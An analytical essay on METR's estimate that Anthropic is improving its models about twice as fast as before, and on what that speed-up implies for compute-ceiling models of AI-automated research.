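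METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
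| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR got a higher figure than Anthropic had published because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument no longer works when the internal models are included.

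Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, part of the measured acceleration comes from underestimating the earlier models.

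METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. A twofold speed-up is consistent with the poor results on InnovationEval because people choose the problems and discard the bad results, while AI does much of the work in between.

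The conclusion surprised METR. It had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so a company would need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to achieve one. Team members still disagreed about the evidence, but most who worked on the project came to accept the twofold estimate. Greenblatt, who had given even odds of a software-only singularity, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

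Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the index may overstate real progress. Epoch AI made a similar point about its own finding that AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR also thinks Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make recent progress look faster. But the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a model had become in practice, and some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

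Nobody outside the two organisations can check the judgement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

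Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

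### What a twofold speed-up implies about the ceiling

METR's estimate is compatible both with Erdil and Barnett's ceiling of about 5 on research input and with the ceiling of about 32 implied by Davidson's lowest value of σ.

First, the estimate has to be converted to apply to software alone. Training compute did not grow any faster, so if software supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, software progress must now be 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. If 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone has made software progress about 2.4 times as fast.

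The next table uses the CES function with equal weights on labour and compute. It assumes that λ is 1 and that experiment compute has stayed on its earlier trend. Each entry is the factor by which AI must have multiplied research labour to produce the speed-up in the first column.

| Speed-up of software progress | Ceiling of 5 (σ = 0.7) | Ceiling of 32 (σ = 0.83) | No ceiling (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
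| 2 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2.4 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 26 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 196 | 27 | 16 |
| 6 | Impossible | 101 | 36 |

At a speed-up of 2.4, the three columns differ by less than a factor of two, so telling them apart would require knowing whether AI has multiplied Anthropic's research labour by about six, seven or ten. The staff's own figure of 12 is higher than all three, but METR does not trust it. Answers in METR's wider survey were lower than any of the three.

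The result changes if parallel researchers get in one another's way. With λ at 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, a ceiling of 5 on research input would limit the speed-up of software progress to about 2.6-fold, however many researchers a lab had. A 2.4-fold speed-up would be close to that limit, and Anthropic would need almost 500 times its earlier research labour to achieve that speed-up. With a ceiling of 32, it would need about 34 times its earlier labour. If METR's central estimate is right, a low ceiling and a large penalty for parallel work probably cannot both be right.

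This is some evidence against the strictest version of Erdil and Barnett's argument, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with it. If the overall pace has risen only 1.3-fold, AI has sped up software about 1.5-fold, and about five times as much research labour would be enough to produce that speedup, even with the low ceiling and λ at 0.6. The ceiling may also have risen. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, and if its compute for experiments has grown faster than before, AI explains less of the speedup. METR is confident that compute did not drive the acceleration, but it is referring to training compute.

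At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made almost an extra year of progress in twelve months. If AI caused 80% of that extra progress, it contributed about 0.7 of a year, or roughly a fivefold gain in effective compute if a normal year brings a tenfold gain. That is within the tenfold limit that Erdil and Barnett expect on a fixed stock of chips, though compute was growing during this period. But the gain counts against their view that automating parts of research brings only marginal benefits.

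### Observations that could separate the forecasts

If software supplied half of earlier progress, a fivefold limit on the speed of software progress allows an overall pace of at most three times the old one, while a 32-fold limit allows about 16 times. A ceiling of 5 would therefore be very hard to defend if Anthropic progressed at four times its old pace for a year and experiment compute had not grown faster than before. A pace that stayed near twice the old one while AI took over much more of the work would be evidence for a low ceiling.

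How speed changes with AI labour would show this earlier. According to the table, raising a speed-up from twofold to fourfold takes about 36 times as much research labour with a ceiling of 5, about six times as much with a ceiling of 32, and four times as much with no ceiling. Anthropic gave METR data on how much it spends running AI agents. If that spending rose tenfold and progress hardly changed, a shortage of compute for experiments would be a likely cause. Better choice of experiments would make the comparison less clear, because researchers would learn more from each unit of compute.

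It also matters whether the pace is still rising, which METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't show because it is an average over the whole period since October 2025. Anthropic may have moved to a pace of 1.9 early on and stayed there, as it would after a one-time gain from better tools. Or the pace may have climbed steadily from its old value to about 2.8 by October 2026, which also averages 1.9. If it kept climbing by the same amount each year, it would reach about 4.6 by October 2027. Both scenarios end inside the range that METR considers plausible. thezvi's post, which says full recursive self-improvement is possibly less than a year away, relies on a simple extrapolation and so assumes something like a steady climb.

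METR found no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. Erdil and Barnett expect experiment compute to be the most important limit, so this finding bears more directly on their argument than any other in the report. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Compute could also slow progress considerably without stopping it, which is all that a ceiling of 5 requires.

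Evidence from before full automation is also a weak guide to the ceiling that compute sets on research speed. If AI did 58% of the work on every project instantly, projects would finish 2.4 times as fast, whatever the ceiling. A low ceiling would become the main obstacle only once AI could do almost all of the work. A company that divided its chips carefully would show signs of this as it happened, because it would move chips from experiments to AI agents only until the chips were worth more in experiments.

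McCandlish said in November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress. The analysis would help separate the two ceilings only if it showed how the company's spending on agents and its compute for experiments had changed alongside that speed. Anthropic has said it wants to keep similar information from competitors.
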